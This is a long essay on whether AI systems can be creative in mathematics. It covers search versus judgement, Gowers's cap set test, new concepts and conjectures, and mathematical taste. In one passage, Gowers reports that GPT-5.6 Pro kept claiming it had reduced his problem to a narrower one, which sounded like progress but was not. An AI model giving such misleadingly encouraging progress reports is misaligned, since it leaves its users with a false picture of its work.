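Gowers thinks it is too simple to explain the difference by saying that a counterexample needs only one object while a proof has to cover every case, because both kinds of result can be stated as the existence of an object. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes. Strictly speaking, he proved that there is a number *N* such that every odd number above *N* is a sum of three primes. People don't describe his theorem as finding an example of such an *N*,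 because the hard part was showing that the three primes always exist.

Efim Gluskin's 1981 result has a very similar form. He proved that there is a fixed number *c* such that, for every *n*, there are two ways of measuring length in *n* dimensions that differ by at least *c* times *n* on a standard scale. Mathematicians do call this an example, because the hard part was finding the two ways of measuring length. Proving general theorems also involves finding things, such as a useful intermediate claim, so a system that was simply good at finding things should be good at those proofs too.

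What people call a counterexample also depends on what they believed beforehand. Gowers doubts that many experts were convinced that all groups are sofic, so he would call the non-sofic group a first example rather than a counterexample. Beliefs may also help explain the pattern because a counterexample can go unnoticed for decades while most people are trying to prove the conjecture, as they were with unit distances.

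By December 2026 the pattern was much weaker. Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is a general claim. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that on 6 October OpenAI had already announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. On 26 October OpenAI also released a claimed proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. That conjecture is about sets that contain a needle pointing in every direction.

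Gowers also argued that if models were better than people at all of mathematics, they would have produced a flood of results, because they work so fast. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts less than two months later. Some were partial or wrong, but by his reasoning the release suggests that the gap between models and people had narrowed.

### Eight ways to find an example

Gowers begins his explanation by noting that language models clearly know a lot of mathematics and work fast enough to make many failed attempts. He lists eight methods that mathematicians use to find examples, and considers which ones suit these strengths.

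| Method | Small illustration | Gowers's view |
|---|---|---|
| Try standard examples | Test a claim about voting rules on majority rule and on dictatorship | Suits models |
| Build the object bit by bit, meeting one condition at a time | Write a decimal that differs from the first number on a list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on | Suits models |
| Pick an object at random | Colour lines by tossing a coin | Suits models, unless the proof that it works needs new ideas |
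| Show that almost every object works | Fractions take up no length on the number line, so almost every number is irrational | Suits models |
| Leave details open until the argument settles them | To get remainders of 2 on division by 3 and 3 on division by 5, write 3*k* + 2, then find that *k* = 2 works | Needs judgement |
| Try to prove the opposite | See which step of the proof fails, and look for an object that makes it fail | Needs judgement |
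| Guess, work out what went wrong, and guess again | Adjust a design after each failed test | Needs judgement |
| Combine standard examples in standard ways | Multiply two known structures together | Not classified |

The random method is surprisingly powerful. Take 100 points and colour each line between two of them red or blue by tossing a coin. Any ten of the points have 45 lines between them, which are all the same colour with probability 2/2^45. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten points, so the average number of one-coloured groups of ten is

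17.3 trillion × 2/2^45 ≈ 0.98.

The average is below 1, so at least one colouring has no such group, even though we haven't found it. Erdős published this argument in 1947, and a model that has read hundreds of variations can easily try it on a new problem. But applying the method sometimes takes a new idea. Gluskin also used random objects, and his choice of random shapes was original and influential.

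The methods that need judgement all require someone to tell whether an unfinished attempt is making progress. Gowers calls this ability a "nose". He suspected that models did not yet have it to the same degree as people, partly because of his conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro. The model often suggested approaches that seemed promising until he thought about them carefully. It also tended to report that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. These reports sounded encouraging at first, but after five of them there was no obvious progress.

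This is one expert's impression of one model, which newer models have since replaced. Gowers thought models would probably develop a nose quite soon. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* rightly criticises news coverage that made him sound like a sceptic.

### What pruning saves

Suppose a proof takes 10 steps and there are 20 options at each step, which makes 20^10 possible paths, or about 10 trillion. Someone with good judgment who keeps only the best 3 options at each step has 3^10 = 59,049 paths left. Checking those at one minute each takes 41 days, while checking every path would take about 19 million years.

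Speed only partly makes up for poor judgement. With 20 options per step, a machine a million times as fast as a person can search fewer than five steps deeper in the same time, because 20^5 is more than 3 million. With 3 options per step, it can search 12 steps deeper.

However, pruning can also remove the right path. If a mathematician keeps the right option 90% of the time at each step, the right path survives all ten steps only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Suppose keeping 5 options instead of 3 raises the 90% to 98%. The right path then survives 82% of the time, but there are 9.8 million paths to try, about 165 times as many. A machine may be able to try that many paths, which a person can't do.

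These numbers are invented, but they show how a machine with no better judgement than an expert could find something experts keep missing. Lichtman's comparison of the proof of Erdős problem 1196 to a neglected chess opening fits this explanation. The unit distance conjecture also fits, because most people had ruled out the branch that contained the answer.

Gowers also concludes that if models can succeed by searching widely, their training may do little to teach them to prune. Their methods could then fail on problems with deep search trees and many branches, and people might keep an advantage there for a while.

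### Can more attempts make up for a small chance?

If *p* is the chance of success per attempt, the formula for repeated runs, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, gives a 95% chance of at least one success after about 3/*p* attempts. In First Proof's October tests, GPT-6 Astra's attempts cost an average of $3.60 per problem. At that price, the cost would be:

| Chance per attempt | Attempts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
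| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 in 59,049 (a random path in the pruned tree) | 177,000 | $640,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $11 million |
| 1 in 10 trillion (a random path in the full tree) | 31 trillion | $110 trillion |

A company might well spend $11 million on a famous problem, but nobody can spend $110 trillion. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for mediocre judgement but not for a complete lack of it. In an interview with Epoch AI before the major results of 2026, Daniel Litt guessed that the models of the time could settle some "mildly interesting" conjectures in something like a million attempts.

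The formula fails if attempts are not independent. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a set of 100 problems might have a 1% chance on each problem, in which case 500 attempts per problem should solve about 99 of them. Or it might always solve the same problem and never any other, in which case the same number of attempts would solve only one.

Searching more widely also fails if the checker is unreliable. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and the checker wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 10,000. A million attempts will then produce about one correct proof and 100 wrong ones that the checker accepts. Lean almost removes this problem.

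Published costs can make repetition look cheaper than it is. OpenAI said it spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten August results, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it solved one problem in ten, the real cost was up to $20,000 per solution.

The August work on the Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit the idea that models succeed mainly by making huge numbers of attempts. It took 31 million tokens. Even if the model had explored a new path every 1,000 tokens, it would have tried only 31,000 paths. The small tree above has 10 trillion, so the model must have left nearly all the possible paths untried.

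The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Gowers has also said GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* describes how that model improved a bound by Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student, from exponential to polynomial. Rajagopal said the model took less than an hour to find and prove an idea that he would have been proud to have after a week or two. As far as he could tell, the idea was "completely original", although the methods were similar to his own. A single attempt can involve a lot of searching, but these searches were short and found the right approach.

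### People search too

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, thought that people's ideas come from search. They described problem solving as a search through possible steps, guided by rules of thumb, and considered creative thinking a special case of problem solving. The contrast between having ideas and searching assumes instead that people's ideas come from something else.

Simon gave the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by blind trial would take an average of 50 billion billion attempts. If each dial clicks faintly at the right setting, a burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 attempts. The burglar is still searching, but the clicks show when a partial solution is right. Gowers's nose serves the same purpose in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Pro's repeated reductions were like clicks at the wrong settings, because they misleadingly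 suggested progress.

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention", much as evolution does. By "blind" he meant that thinkers can't know beforehand which ideas will work, not that every idea is equally likely to occur to them. Dean Simonton developed this theory and used it to explain why creative people have so many bad ideas. Critics reply that experts' guesses are far from blind, because knowledge guides them. That seems right, but it only means that experts rule out many poor options before becoming aware of them.

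Searching and having an idea can also be parts of the same discovery. Euler conjectured that three fourth powers can never add up to another fourth power. In the Epoch AI interview, Litt mentions that Noam Elkies found a counterexample in 1988 with a very clever computer search:

2,682,440⁴ + 15,365,639⁴ + 18,796,760⁴ = 20,615,673⁴.

A search of every set of three numbers up to that size would cover about 10^21 sets. Elkies used the theory of elliptic curves to work out where to look, and then searched there by computer.

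If Newell and Simon were right, a model that searches may still have ideas. To tell whether it does, we would need to know how well it chooses what to try. The answer matters less than it seems to the argument that creativity limits the automation of research, because either answer counts against one of that argument's premises.

### Can a machine learn judgement?

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster called OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second and evaluated them with rules that came largely from its builders. Two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing tens of millions of games against itself. It examined about 60,000 positions a second and still beat Stockfish,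 a leading program that examined about 60 million.

AlphaZero is good evidence that a machine can learn to prune its search, even when it is fast enough to search widely. But this is easier to learn in chess than in mathematics. Every chess game ends with a result and the program can always play another, while an unfinished proof has no score to show how close the attempt came.

Gowers notes that models also get little help from what they read, because published proofs leave out the dead ends. Human students face the same problem, and he thinks they overcome it largely by doing research themselves. Reinforcement learning gives models some practice of this kind. He suggests penalising a model during training when it explores too many dead ends or takes an answer from the literature. He also proposes testing weaker models that have been partly shielded from the literature on a carefully designed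 set of problems, which would make it easier to tell whether a model came up with an idea itself or had read it.

In May 2026, Litt told Castelvecchi that he did not understand why AI systems weren't already making big discoveries, given their superhuman knowledge, strong reasoning and inability to get tired. He thought it was unclear whether people have some "secret sauce" that makes them uniquely creative. *Nature* published his comments on 21 May, the day after OpenAI announced the unit distance disproof. ScienceAlert's *Stunning AI Solution For 80-Year-Old Problem Shocks Mathematicians* quotes Litt calling the disproof "the first result produced autonomously by an AI that I find interesting in itself".

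Either a lack of nose or a lack of time could explain why the discoveries had not come sooner. In the Epoch AI interview, Litt said that the biggest obstacle was that models could not do any task that takes a person six months. He rarely solves a problem with one brilliant idea, and usually has to spend months on it first. He also suggested that a new technique may just be a hundred known things put together, though he wasn't sure that time was the only other thing needed.

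Later events give his suggestion some support. In the same *Nature* article, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said that models could soon write ten-page proofs but not hundred-page ones. By August, Claude had written the 120-page proof about the six-dimensional sphere, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript in September was 166 pages long. The big discoveries came as models became able to sustain long arguments, but the models may also have improved in other ways over those months, so this doesn't prove that length was the obstacle.

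### The cap set test

Gowers said he would be confident that AI had cleared the hurdle if it found a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap set problem. FunSearch looked for large cap sets, whereas the 2016 proof limits how large they can be. Before then, mathematicians knew only that a cap set's share of all 3^*n* strings in *n* dimensions shrinks slightly faster than 1/*n*. Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach found a new method for a similar problem, and Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt soon adapted it to show that the largest cap set has fewer than about 2.756^*n* strings, apart from a constant factor. In 200 dimensions, 1/*n* is one string in 200, while the new limit is about one in 8 million.

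The proof is short. In a version that Tao wrote down soon afterwards, we count in threes, so that 3 is the same as 0. For three strings *x*, *y* and *z*, multiply together the factors

1 − (*x*ᵢ + *y*ᵢ + *z*ᵢ)²

for every position *i*. The product is 1 if the strings add up to 0 in every position, and 0 otherwise. Three strings from a cap set can add up to 0 only if they are all the same string. So if we put the values for a cap set of size *S* into a three-dimensional table, it has 1s along the diagonal and 0s everywhere else.

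We can now count how many simple pieces it takes to build this table, where a simple piece is a function of one string multiplied by a function of the other two. A diagonal table needs at least *S* pieces. But if we expand the product, every term has a degree of at most 2*n*, shared among *x*, *y* and *z*, so at least one of the three has a degree of at most 2*n*/3. Grouping the terms by that low-degree part gives at most 3*M* pieces, where *M* is the number of ways to give each position an exponent of 0, 1 or 2 with a total of at most 2*n*/3. Hence

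*S* ≤ 3*M*.

The average total is *n*, so low totals become very rare as *n* grows. In eight dimensions *M* is 927, which means that a cap set can contain at most 2,781 of the 6,561 strings. (FunSearch's has 512.)

Gowers said that the method was utterly different from anything he had thought of trying, and that a flurry of work followed as people learned what it could do. But mathematicians had already used polynomials in related counting arguments, so a proof can pass his test even if its techniques are not entirely new. Failing the test would show little, since most good theorems proved by people would fail it too. He also admits that an idea that looks original may be hidden in the training data.

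As of December 2026, Gowers does not appear to have said that any AI result passes. People used the technique from the unit distance disproof to disprove another major conjecture within a week, but when Gowers wrote his post almost three months later, he still thought there might be a hurdle. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, he told a reporter, in Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, "I don't want to say it’s all over", but added that he certainly didn't want to say the opposite.

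Gowers (2026) went further in one respect on 17 September, writing in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that language models could now clearly prove interesting theorems without the insights into human methods that his Cambridge group had been looking for. He called this a "bitter lesson", after Richard Sutton's essay arguing that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods based on human understanding. Gowers thus concedes that AI may not need to work as people do, but leaves open whether it can sense which ideas are promising.

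The test is hard to apply to the Navier–Stokes proof because few people can follow it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano said that the paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it taught people much. According to Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version does not match the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

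The Riemann proof is a stronger candidate. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called the quasi-Riemann result "a colossal shock" and the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". He was talking about what had been proved, but Gowers's test is about the method. The best evidence on the method is Alpöge's letter, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he started from two ideas in a simpler setting, one of them "already new and shocking". Claude then suggested that, for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain of theta lifts should be √*X* long, which is a million lifts for the first trillion numbers.

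Alpöge was amazed by this suggestion, yet in the same letter he asks what else the length could have been. That combination of surprise and inevitability is close to what Gowers wants, but so far it is the judgement of one of the discoverers. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, said the proof does not answer the question "why?" at all. Gowers's test also requires that a method seem beautiful and natural with hindsight, and specialists will need to understand the proof much better before they can judge that.

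## Can AI choose problems, invent concepts and build theories?

In August 2026 OpenAI's model found the first group that is not sofic. The mathematician Mikhail Gromov had thought of the property in 1999, and others then asked whether every group has it. People also posed the other famous questions that AI systems settled in 2026. Some mathematicians think the deepest creativity lies in choosing questions and inventing concepts. If they are right, a machine could solve every problem people give it and still lack that creativity.

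David Bessis, best known for proving a classical conjecture about reflection groups, says in *The fall of the theorem economy* that one of his own definitions was the "magic ingredient" in the proof. He calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite of the much better mathematician" who wrote the definitions. An online essay, *The Age of Proofs is over, the Time of the Definition has come*, predicts that mathematicians will matter mainly for their definitions once machines make proofs easy to produce. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026) reports a rough consensus at a symposium held that spring, before the unit distance disproof, that defining the right concepts and deciding which questions matter remain human tasks.

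In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), the number theorist Peter Sarnak says that mathematicians like to divide people into "problem solvers and theory builders". He considers his former student Jacob Tsimerman both. In 2018 Tsimerman and two colleagues proved a conjecture from the 1970s, and in doing so developed a general method for finding hidden algebraic structure in certain spaces. People often end up building theories in order to solve hard problems, so we can't assume that a system that only solves problems will never build one.

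### Where new mathematics comes from

Gangloff's August 2026 paper is partly a reply to Zahavy, who left open what a "jump" to new premises would look like in mathematics. Gangloff describes four ways mathematicians have found new concepts and connections, and also distinguishes two kinds of conjecture.

Some concepts come from studying an existing practice. In 1936 Turing took the routine of a human clerk who calculates by following a rulebook and turned it into a precise definition, now called the Turing machine. George Boole had done something similar earlier for reasoning with "and", "or" and "not".

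Other concepts come from science. Physicists used entropy to study heat and gases. In the late 1950s Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai realised that a version of it could help with a question in pure mathematics: when are two endless random processes the same process with different labels? For independent trials such as coin tosses, the entropy per trial is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where the *pᵢ* are the probabilities of the outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair three-sided die about 1.58 bits, so no relabelling can turn one into the other. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that processes of this kind with equal entropy are always the same in this sense. Four outcomes with a probability of 1/4 each give 2 bits, and so do five outcomes with probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8.

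A hard problem can also lead to a new concept. Suppose we remove two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and try to cover the other 62 squares with dominoes. We can prove this is impossible by counting colours. The missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but each domino covers one of each. Évariste Galois had a similar but much more far-reaching idea. By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no general formula built from roots solves every equation of degree five. Some of these equations, such as *x*⁵ = 2, do have such a formula, but others, such as *x*⁵ = *x* + 1, don't. Galois studied the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions that preserve all the algebraic relations between them. These rearrangements form a group, and its structure determines whether a formula exists.

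Mathematicians also make progress by connecting distant fields. Gangloff separates cases where both fields already have quantities to compare from cases where connecting them requires new machinery. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that the unit distance disproof used advanced number theory to answer a question about dots on paper. But Erdős's grid had already linked the two subjects, so the model probably extended a connection rather than building one.

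Gangloff's distinction between conjectures depends on why people take them up. Some come from noticing a pattern. Others are worth trying because of what they would deliver. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey supposed that Fermat's Last Theorem was false, so that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for some positive whole numbers and a prime *n* of at least 5. He used these numbers to write down the curve

*y*² = *x*(*x* − *aⁿ*)(*x* + *bⁿ*)

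and suggested that it would lack a property called modularity. Ken Ribet proved that it would. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, then proved that all curves in a class that includes this one are modular, so the numbers cannot exist. Mathematicians pursued Frey's suggestion because it offered a way to settle Fermat's problem.

### Do current systems only search for what the question names?

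Gangloff thinks current systems do well when the question already specifies the type of object to look for. FunSearch, for example, looked for cap sets because people told it to. He doubts that these systems can decide, as Turing did, that a new type of object is worth having.

He infers this from the fact that nearly all the headline discoveries by August 2026 were examples or constructions. But that pattern may reflect how people choose tasks more than what the systems can do. Companies prefer results they can check and announce, and a system probably won't become known for its definitions if nobody asks it for any.

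It is also unclear what counts as a type of object. FunSearch could only revise a ranking rule, so Gangloff's description fits it well. A language model that writes proofs has much more freedom, because a proof can include new definitions. For example, a model asked which equations of degree five have formulas could define a group in its proof. If "a proof" counts as a single fixed type, Galois was also searching within a fixed type.

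The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is some evidence against Gangloff's argument that recombination is better suited to searching for examples than to the kind of reorganisation that general theorems can require. It doesn't refute him, because Riemann posed the question in 1859, Alpöge may have had the central idea, and the methods that specialists have identified so far are old.

Gangloff says he would lose his bet if a system proposed a new category of object whose consequences later justified it. As of December 2026, there seems to be no clear case of this. But four months is a very short time for such a test, and Galois would also have failed it in that time. He wrote up his theory by 1831, Joseph Liouville published it in 1846, and groups became a standard subject only decades later.

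### Writing research problems

Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, tested whether language models can pose good research problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces. One model wrote a problem, another criticised it, and the first revised it until the second approved it. Chen and Jiang asked for unsolved problems with deep insight, links between fields and a simple statement, and gave the Riemann hypothesis and the Poincaré conjecture as examples.

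The system produced 665 problems. Chen and Jiang report that many were unknown to experts and had "unique research value". They do not say how many experts took part, how the experts judged the problems or what share they liked, so we can't calculate a success rate. Chen and Jiang also concede that the problems are "not so exciting" and that none resembles the Poincaré conjecture.

Part of one of their two printed examples is easy, which they do not mention. The example concerns exotic spheres, which have the same overall shape as ordinary spheres but a different smooth structure. An endless space that nowhere curves like a saddle has a finite core called its soul. For an infinitely long cylinder, the soul is a circle around it. The last part of the problem is whether an exotic sphere can be the soul of such a space. It has been clear that one can since 1974, when Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang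 Meyer found an exotic sphere that has no saddle-like curvature itself. Combining this sphere with a line, as a circle is combined with a line to make a cylinder, gives a space that has the sphere as its soul.

The problem also includes the questions of which exotic spheres can appear this way and whether more twisted constructions work, and these may be harder. Still, the critic model approved the whole problem as research-level, and Chen and Jiang call it deep and highly non-trivial. A question's novelty is hard to check because a known result may answer the question without mentioning it.

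The models were GPT-5 and GPT-5.3, so the study doesn't show what the best systems of December 2026 could do. *From Solvers to Research* still lists generating conjectures and concepts among five priorities for the field.

### Making conjectures

Programs have proposed conjectures since the 1970s. Douglas Lenat's AM, which he completed at Stanford in 1976, started with about a hundred simple concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for changing them and rating the results. One rule was to look at extreme cases. After AM reached the concept of a divisor, it looked for numbers with very few divisors and so found the primes, which have exactly two. It later arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

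AM found little that mathematicians didn't already know, and it eventually stopped producing interesting ideas. Lenat later thought it had worked partly because it stored its concepts as short programs in the programming language Lisp, and small changes to such programs often produce meaningful mathematics. Critics also complained that his descriptions of AM didn't match the program.

In the 1980s, another program, Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, conjectured inequalities between known properties of networks. Mathematicians took some of these conjectures seriously, and Fan Chung published a proof of one in 1988. Graffiti fits Gangloff's description closely, because Fajtlowicz had decided in advance what form its conjectures would take.

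In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind and several universities used machine learning to find a conjecture about knots. Mathematicians can describe a knot algebraically, for example by a whole number called its signature, or geometrically, such as by the volume of the space around it. The team trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. Its accuracy suggested that the two descriptions were connected, and three of the measurements mattered most to its predictions. The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured that it was about twice the signature, with an error limited by the volume. They then found knots that broke this rule, changed the limit on the error and proved the corrected version.

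Gangloff uses this case to distinguish noticing a connection from explaining it. The network revealed a correlation, but people defined the slope and proved the theorem. Similarly, in 2022, Yang-Hui He and colleagues were trying to understand earlier machine-learning results on elliptic curves. They averaged a standard quantity over thousands of curves and found unexpected waves, which number theorists now call murmurations. People could have noticed the waves decades earlier, but nobody had plotted the averages.

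Language models probably do better with conjectures that serve a goal. Gangloff accepts that AI provers can work backwards from a theorem, guess an intermediate claim and check whether it helps. Claude amazed Alpöge by suggesting how long the chain of theta lifts should be, and this suggestion looks like an ambitious guess of that kind. But it concerned only the chain's length, whereas Frey connected Fermat's equation to modularity, which had seemed unrelated.

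### Concepts that other people used

A program can easily invent a definition, so we need to know whether anyone else found it useful. In the late 1990s Simon Colton's program HR, named after Hardy and Ramanujan, built new concepts by applying a few general operations to old ones. One of its concepts was whole numbers that are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Colton called these numbers "refactorable" and made a conjecture about how common they are. Joshua Zelinsky proved the conjecture in 2002 for all large enough numbers.

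However, the concept was new only to HR, since Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had defined the same numbers in 1990, and it has remained a curiosity.

A better recent candidate for a new concept is the random chains that Alexeev and colleagues extracted from GPT-5.4 Pro's proof of Erdős problem 1196. They called these von Mangoldt chains and used them to prove further results. Gangloff expects a genuinely new concept to be short and to let people prove results they could not prove before, and the chains fit this description fairly well. But people wrote the definition, and the underlying method was partly old.

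The natural slope and the von Mangoldt chains both began with something a machine found, which people then defined as a concept. This may reflect how developers train the machines. If they reward only proofs that pass a check, a good definition adds no reward unless it makes a proof easier to find. Alexander Gamburd similarly argues in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that this training doesn't favour readable proofs over unreadable ones. Developers could reward good definitions too, if they could measure the quality of a definition.

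### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

After AI systems began to solve olympiad problems, Tsimerman asked Sarnak what a machine would have to do for him to take it seriously. Gamburd describes Sarnak's answer, which he calls the AlphaZero Test because AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone. The tester gives a prover "no access to any outside data or theory" and asks whether the Ramanujan conjecture is true.

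The conjecture itself needs little mathematics. Ramanujan multiplied out an endless product:

*x*(1 − *x*)²⁴(1 − *x*²)²⁴(1 − *x*³)²⁴… = *x* − 24*x*² + 252*x*³ − 1,472*x*⁴ + 4,830*x*⁵ − …

In 1916 Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime *p*, the size of the number in front of *x^p* is at most 2*p*^(11/2). For *p* = 5 the limit is about 13,975, and the number is 4,830. Anyone can check more cases, but Pierre Deligne's 1974 proof for every prime relied on theories that Alexander Grothendieck and others had spent decades building.

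Sarnak predicts that a prover would fail, as it would on most other theorems whose proofs depend on such theories. He expects machines to produce "elementary statistical derivatives of the theories" that people have made, much as the program Stockfish extended human chess knowledge. Gamburd concludes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof resembles Stockfish because it started from human work. By the same reasoning, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also resemble Stockfish.

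Deligne would also have failed the test, since he had read Grothendieck. It took many mathematicians 58 years to settle the conjecture, so the test compares a machine with a whole community. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Woit (2022), in *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, saying that AlphaZero played roughly as many games in a few hours as elite players had played and studied in all of history. It might be fairer to train a system only on mathematics from before 1916 and then let it work for a long time.

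Nobody appears to have run either version. A system could pass by finding an enormous elementary proof instead of building a theory. Sarnak says if he is wrong, we could end up knowing that important statements are true without understanding why. If systems failed, automation would be limited only where research needs a new theory, since machines can use existing ones.

### An oracle that makes no definitions

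Tsimerman has imagined an oracle that can settle any mathematical statement but does not create definitions. People using it would still have to decide what to ask and invent the concepts needed to ask it.

Some writers think this would leave out the most important part of mathematics. *Mathematical understanding* suggests that understanding is what definitions, proofs and theories give us beyond knowing that some statements are true. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and human understanding its product. If he is right, an oracle could answer every question without producing the human understanding that is the purpose of mathematics.

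But people could use such an oracle to find definitions. Suppose we want a definition, written in exactly 1,000 binary digits, that allows a ten-page proof of a certain theorem. "Such a definition exists" is itself a mathematical statement, so the oracle can settle it. If the answer is yes, we ask whether one exists that starts with 0. If none does, the definition must start with 1. We then ask about the second digit, and so on. After about 1,000 questions we have the whole definition, although there were 2^1,000 possibilities.

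No real system is close to this powerful, but the example shows that proving or disproving statements and making definitions are less separate than they seem, provided someone can state precisely what a definition should achieve. That is easy if the goal is a shorter proof of one theorem, but much harder if it is a concept that will matter in fifty years.

Tsimerman expects real AI to do more than his oracle does. In July 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that AI would be better than mathematicians at doing mathematics within two years. In another interview that summer, he guessed that AI would also surpass them in aesthetics and coming up with problems in about five years. He stressed his uncertainty about these forecasts.

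### Could a machine learn taste?

Mathematicians call the ability to recognise worthwhile questions and concepts "taste". Woit quotes John von Neumann's 1947 warning that a field far from its roots in experience may become "a disorganized mass of details and complexities". Von Neumann thought people with exceptionally good taste could prevent this.

In the comments on Woit's post, the mathematician Peter Shor suggested that the surest sign of a worthwhile direction is that its results are exactly what another field needs. Entropy passes this test. Another commenter, Eric Lehman, thought a machine might learn to predict such uses because it can store far more information than any person about which mathematics has proved useful.

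One could train a model on definitions from before 1960, for example, and reward it for predicting which ones people would use in other fields by 2010. The model's training data must not contain the answers, which rules out current models unless someone retrains them on old texts. Very important concepts are rare, so the model would have few successes to learn from. And people may use a concept because it is fashionable or because a famous mathematician introduced it, so the model might learn to predict popularity instead of value.

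Simple measures of usefulness can also be misleading. If a definition takes 200 symbols to state and saves 30 symbols in each of 50 proofs, it saves 1,300 symbols overall. But an abbreviation for a common phrase could save just as much without containing any idea. Gangloff repeats Tao's warning that generative AI is especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which says a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

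Machines do have the advantage of being able to test a concept quickly. A researcher could give a system 1,000 open statements, once with a new definition and once without it, and see whether the definition helps. The 2,000 attempts would cost $7,200 at GPT-6 Astra's cost of $3.60 per problem in First Proof's October tests. Gangloff accepts that candidates can be scored in this general way, but says that this doesn't explain where a new type of candidate comes from. A language model could at least suggest some, and training could then reward it for suggestions that score well.

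Such a test would still measure only how well a definition helps with questions people have already asked. One of the most important uses of groups is to classify subatomic particles, which nobody was asking about in 1831.

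## Has the claimed limit stayed in one place?

When the mathematician Alain Connes explained in 2000 why the Millennium Prizes existed, he said that the seven problems "are totally inaccessible to computers". Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* contrasts his remark with OpenAI's claim in September 2026 that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. By then many doubts about AI had shifted to whether it could choose problems and build theories. If the supposed limit moves whenever a machine reaches it, we have some reason to doubt that AI's lack of creativity will last. But we need to check whether people said that AI could never do these things or only that it couldn't do them yet.

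### Doubts from 2024 to January 2026

In November 2024 Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest FrontierMath problems and guessed that AI would take at least several years to solve them. Less than two years later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch AI had added since. Tao underestimated how fast AI would improve, but he never said the problems were permanently out of its reach.

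The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim wrote in 2025 that language models were "pretty terrible at anything close to research level maths". According to FQxI's *How Good Are LLMs at Maths and Physics?* (2025), he also called the speed of their improvement astounding. Later results don't refute his criticism, since it described the models of the time, and his remark about their improvement has held up well.

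In July 2025, Daniel Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Alpöge and Claude announced their proof 16 months later. Litt was saying that nobody could clearly see such a proof coming, so the announcement does not make his answer a failed prediction. He listed obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but allowed that some or all of them might soon disappear or already have disappeared.

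Thomas Bloom's comments in January 2026 are harder to assess. GPT-5 had just helped two people solve an Erdős problem, and Bloom was impressed that AI could do research of any level. *Does AI create new ideas, or just repeat old ones?*, a New York Times article in The Star, reports that he still had not seen evidence that AI could generate ideas that humans couldn't. He added, "I would be surprised if that happened anytime soon."

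Three months later GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196 with a strategy that surprised specialists, as Nature reported, and in May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Bloom was wrong within months if he meant ideas that people had failed to have. If he meant ideas that no person could have, neither result clearly counts against him, since Melanie Matchett Wood thought a group of experts could have found the disproof. The first part of his statement is a reporter's paraphrase, so we can't use his exact words to determine which he meant.

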